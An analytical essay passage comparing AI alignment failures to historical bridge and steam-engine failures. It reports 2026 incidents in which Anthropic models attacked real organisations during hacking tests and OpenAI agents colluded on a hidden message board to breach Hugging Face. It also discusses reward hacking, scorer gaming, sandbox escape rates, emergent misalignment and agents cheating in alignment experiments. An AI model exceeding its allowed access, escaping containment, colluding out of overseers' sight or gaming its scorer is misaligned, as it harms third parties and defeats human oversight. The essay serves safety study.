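*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* applies this objection to Hubinger's easiest case. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes and, by some accounts, crashed it into a wall. Earlier steam engines were stationary water pumps, so they had not needed brakes. In the essay's thought experiment, someone in 1765 has to build such a vehicle and will die if he gets it wrong. Similarly, AI developers might correct every fault in one system and then find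 that their methods fail on the next. A little more work would fix the methods, but by then the new system has passed their tests and escaped their control. The essay gives an offhand estimate of a 10 per cent chance of extinction even if alignment is easy and the methods do carry over.

One reader replied that this is not what a steam-engine problem means. If AI improves slowly enough, and developers can test their methods on weaker systems and expect them to work on stronger ones, there may be no single critical try. If they can't, alignment was harder than the steam engine all along. The disagreement is partly about words. The number of attempts needed to solve a problem is separate from the number people get, so a problem that needs only three is still deadly if people get one.

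Defenders of iterative engineering say that people will get many attempts, because developers will build a long series of slightly stronger systems before any that could kill everyone. But smaller steps are safer overall only if the risk per step falls faster than the number of steps grows. Suppose developers take 20 steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of a failure that nobody can repair. The total risk is about 18 per cent. If they take 40 smaller steps, each with half the original risk, the total stays about the same. If each has a quarter of the original risk, the total falls to about 10 per cent.

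Small steps are more useful when trouble grows gradually, as the sag of a girder does, than when it starts suddenly. The Tacoma deck went from harmless bouncing to collapse in about an hour.

The pace of progress also matters. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a "fast takeoff", a sudden leap to systems far beyond human ability. A reader of MIRI's essay *The Problem* argued that if AI systems about as good as people exist for several years before vastly better ones, developers will face the later danger in a very different world. Someone replying, apparently from MIRI's side, conceded that this was a particularly bad place to exaggerate and that the essay probably needed rewriting.

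Those earlier systems might help with alignment research, and Hubinger thinks using them this way is a very good plan. But he warns that researchers would first have to align them, and that a race between companies might leave too little time.

If premise 5 is true, the bridges are also a poor guide to how AI researchers might get the theory they need. Engineers worked out a usable theory of flutter about thirty years after Tacoma Narrows, with the help of the collapse and many wind-tunnel tests. AI researchers could not wait for an equivalent collapse, so they would have to develop their theory from weaker systems, which may not show the behaviour that matters.

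They might also fail. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues admit it is "quite plausible" that the degree of understanding needed for safety is out of reach, though they point out that astronomers once thought the same about understanding the inside of stars. If it is out of reach, premises 4 and 5 would be an argument for not building such systems at all.

### Why theory does not mean pessimism

It would be easy to assume that people who blame the collapses on missing theory should be worried about AI, and that people who blame bad practice should be relaxed. But either explanation can support either attitude:

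| Explanation of the collapses | Reason for calm about AI | Reason for alarm about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of theory | Engineers closed the gaps and went on to build longer bridges | They closed them after the bridges had fallen |
| Failure of practice | Developers may already know most of what they need to do | Competent engineers knew what to do, or saw warnings, and still failed to act |

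David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues for theory but is not among the most pessimistic. Transformer reports that he has found current models more aligned than he expected, although the low end of his estimate of existential risk from AI is still 5 per cent. The steam-engine essay, by contrast, expresses alarm even on the assumption that alignment is easy. In one of its scenarios, a company knows how to align its system but does not take the time because it is afraid of being overtaken by a rival.

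*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) argues that AI safety research often neglects mistakes in specifying, building, testing and maintaining real systems, although this is often where safety problems are worst and easiest to address. A better theory would not correct such mistakes by itself. Henry Noble, for example, did not need new science to report the loose ties on the Tay Bridge.

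## Whether AI's failures so far call for theory or for better practice

In July 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Both later published reports detailed enough to place the failures on the six-level scale, which runs from behaviour that nobody knew about (level 1) to warnings that nobody acted on (level 6). In each case people had made ordinary mistakes with known remedies, but the systems had also behaved in ways their developers had not expected and could only partly explain.

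### The open connection in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic uses "capture-the-flag" exercises to measure how well its Claude models can attack computers. A model has to break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve a piece of secret text. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

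*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

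The open connection belongs at level 5, where the design is right but the builders depart from it. A check of whether the machines could reach the internet, made before the tests began, could have found the fault. Anthropic lists that check, live monitoring and more thorough reading of the transcripts among the measures that might have prevented the incidents. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed, so the problem had gone unnoticed for about six months.

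Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written in their reasoning that everything around them was simulated. More than a month later, Anthropic withdrew that judgment and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote.

Anthropic's investigators reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript after editing the evidence in front of it. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the investigators showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence without the rest of the transcript, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in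 whatever way let it continue.

The incidents therefore had two causes, like the imaginary footbridge with a missing bolt and an unexpected sway. One was the open connection, and the other was the failure to stop at the first good evidence that a target was real. Anthropic believes that a sealed environment would have prevented the incidents, but it would have fixed only the first cause. A model that stopped at that evidence would have done little harm even with the connection open.

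### What Anthropic could not explain

The second fault is harder to place on the scale. Anthropic had seen milder versions in earlier models, one of which had rationalised price-fixing in a business simulation, but its tests before release did not reveal anything this severe. A search of its training records found examples of biased reasoning but no single root cause.

Suspension bridge designers were in a similar position before Tacoma Narrows, because they could not tell which movements were dangerous. But there was also a gap in Anthropic's practice. The company had never tested a model on an exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the targets were real. It could have run that test without any theory, if someone had thought of it.

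Anthropic has since built simulations of several such situations. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model misbehaved. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to contain a model. The last column gives results for a simplified copy of the attack that OpenAI's systems carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

| Model | Severely harmful act in a capture-the-flag exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Attack on a simulated Hugging Face |
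|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 | 0 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 | 0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 | 0 |

The newer models generally did better, which is evidence that ordinary engineering is working. But a good result on one test did not reliably predict good results on the others. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, but did something severely harmful in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. Mythos 5 was by far the worst model in those exercises, though it never attacked the simulated Hugging Face.

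Some of this may come from the tests themselves. Another AI system runs them and tries to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic warns against using the results to rank models precisely. The newer models also took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Nobody knows how often they would take such actions against a real target.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

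OpenAI's breach began in a similar kind of test. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by using software tools) got into Hugging Face's systems while they were supposed to be solving cybersecurity exercises in isolation. OpenAI describes several earlier signs of trouble:

| Date | What the agents did | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Used a shared software service to leave each other messages and reach the internet during training | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
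| 27 June | Set off a security alert by scanning the research network | On-call staff traced the alert to a cybersecurity test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service, over which they had gained administrator control | Staff took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 8–9 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Staff detected suspicious activity only on 19 July |

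This is a clear level 6 case. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs. Painters noticed the Dee Bridge sagging, whereas security specialists saw the signs at OpenAI, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise how significant the agents' messages were.

The June alert was probably less obvious at the time than it looks in hindsight, since a test of hacking ability will produce some activity that looks like hacking. It is harder to excuse the decision to resume testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which examines the agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI already had a version of that system but had used it mainly on internal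 coding work.

The agents also exploited software flaws that nobody had previously known about. This is weak evidence for level 1, because security engineers routinely assume that such flaws exist, just as bridge designers assume that some of their steel will be weaker than average. They add independent layers of protection so that one unknown flaw is not enough to cause a breach. OpenAI draws this lesson itself, which required no new science.

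### Whether the agents' conduct was a separate failure

Better containment would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but hundreds of them would still have been disposed to attack it. OpenAI calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and it makes sense to treat their conduct as a second failure with its own causes.

The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked on it with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents took part even though they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task.

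Many of the agents had impossible tasks. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, or 22 per cent, yet these made up 93 per cent of the exercises discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The agents kept going and looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them.

OpenAI and METR disagree about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to copy, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both are forms of reward hacking, which means earning a good score by a route the developers did not intend.

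Reward hacking is an old problem, and developers understand the basic mechanism. Reinforcement learning scores what a system does and strengthens whatever scores well, including cheating. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents in training for copying a hidden answer or tampering with their surroundings, and that both became more common as training went on. To that extent the agents' conduct belongs at level 4, since OpenAI knew the principle and still trained on faulty tasks. OpenAI adds that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure every task is solvable, which is true but is also a reason to check more tasks.

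Someone who knew only that rewards strengthen cheating would have had no reason to expect 700 agents to organise an attack on another company. OpenAI believes that the agents learned to cooperate by training with an official tool for working together, and then cooperated in places where nobody had approved it. OpenAI worked this out afterwards, so this part of the failure is closer to level 1.

Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 in ways that encouraged reward hacking and tested it in the simplified Hugging Face scenario. This model carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight other models in the comparison did so. Investigators of bridge collapses can rarely test a suspected cause so directly. The result suggests that better practice, specifically removing flawed tasks from training, would help a good deal.

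Ordinary safeguards also appear to reduce this behaviour. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents attacked outside systems less than a hundredth as often when they had the instructions and software that its customers use. This shows that the behaviour depends heavily on the agents' setup, but not why it occurs or which other setups would bring it back.

METR did not investigate how training had produced the agents' conduct, because its agreement with OpenAI left that out. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to establish whether a developer can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and whether its fixes address the cause. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Some of the agents in the incident had been running on that same model, and the investigators could not rule out that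 it had misled them, which seems a more serious problem than Yolland's conflict of interest at the Tay inquiry.

The agents experimented with falsifying records of their own work, but their target was the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Anthropic similarly found no sign that its models were pursuing goals beyond the exercise. Neither incident confirms the more extreme predictions about misaligned AI, though both show how much damage a system can do when it tries too hard to finish its task.

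### Narrow training with broad effects

A laboratory result from 2025 is stronger evidence that theory is missing. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans. The original model gave no such answers. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

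The insecure code alone did not cause the effect. When the team changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the broad misbehaviour disappeared. Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and those researchers rated this one highly surprising. This is about as clear a level 1 case as the field has, because the researchers best placed to predict the effect had not expected it.

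Researchers at OpenAI later found patterns inside such models that seemed to represent a badly behaved character, as if the training had taught the model what sort of assistant it was as well as how to write code. They could largely reverse the effect with only a few hundred harmless examples. The explanation came within months, whereas flutter took thirty years to explain. But a developer still cannot calculate which character a new set of training data will encourage.

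### Ten failures that AI systems learned to fix

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, offer some of the best evidence that engineering can work without much theory. They had AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, work on ten known faults one at a time: flattering the user's opinions, giving in to disguised harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in documents, seeking power, deceiving, making unsupported claims, showing social bias, leaking private information, reward hacking and hiding uncertainty.

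Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, apply it to a small model for about half an hour, and see how the model did on three to five benchmarks (standard tests). For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

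The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, so an agent had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, although its simple average would be 53 per cent.

The leading method for each fault also improved results on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose to test on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, also worked. For deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers' ideas. The comparison is not quite fair, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

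In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised that model's alignment score to 65 per cent using only about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

All ten selected methods made the small models worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five cases. The researchers' check let these through because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but none of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

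It is less clear how much this helps with faults that nobody has identified. The unseen benchmarks varied the test's setting or format, but each measured a fault that the researchers had already named. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a benchmark, the agents would have nothing to improve. For example, nobody could have asked these agents before July 2026 to stop hundreds of agents from conspiring against a scorer.

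Fixing known faults might reduce unknown ones if they have a common source. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept separate, and emergent misalignment suggests that training can spread good conduct as well as bad. But Chen and colleagues note that reducing one fault can make another worse. In the Sonnet 5 trial, they therefore had the agent work on all ten faults together and rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them, though they could not check for faults outside those ten. Farquharson's fairings for the Tacoma bridge carried a similar risk.

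### What a safety case could establish before training

One proposal for dealing with unknown faults is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release, and it counts training as part of development.

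OpenAI's experience supports including training. Its agents were already passing unauthorised messages in training two months before the breach, so an argument that covered only the released product would have missed the problem. But a developer who has to make the argument before training starts has no finished system to test. The claims that such a case would probably need differ in how well the developer could support them:

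| Claim | What the developer could offer before training |
|---|---|
| The system cannot reach the internet | Direct tests of the environment |
| Staff will notice dangerous activity and stop it | Drills and staged alarms |
| The training tasks do not reward cheating | Checks on a sample of the tasks |
| The trained system will not look for ways around its limits | Tests of earlier systems, and a reason to expect the new one to be similar |
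| Later tests will reveal any serious fault | An account of which faults training can produce |

The first two claims and most of the third depend on measurement. If OpenAI and Anthropic had been required to prove the first two, they would probably have found the weaknesses that allowed the breaches. The last two depend on understanding how training shapes a system. Without that understanding, the developer is extending a method that worked on the last system and hoping that nothing important has changed, as the designers in Sibly and Walker's study did.

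Measuring during training could make up for some of this. OpenAI now plans to set thresholds for intervening if misbehaviour increases during a run. That might have worked for the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, because its tampering became more common as training went on. It might not have caught the fault in Mythos 5, since Anthropic found that the rate of biased reasoning did not rise during training.
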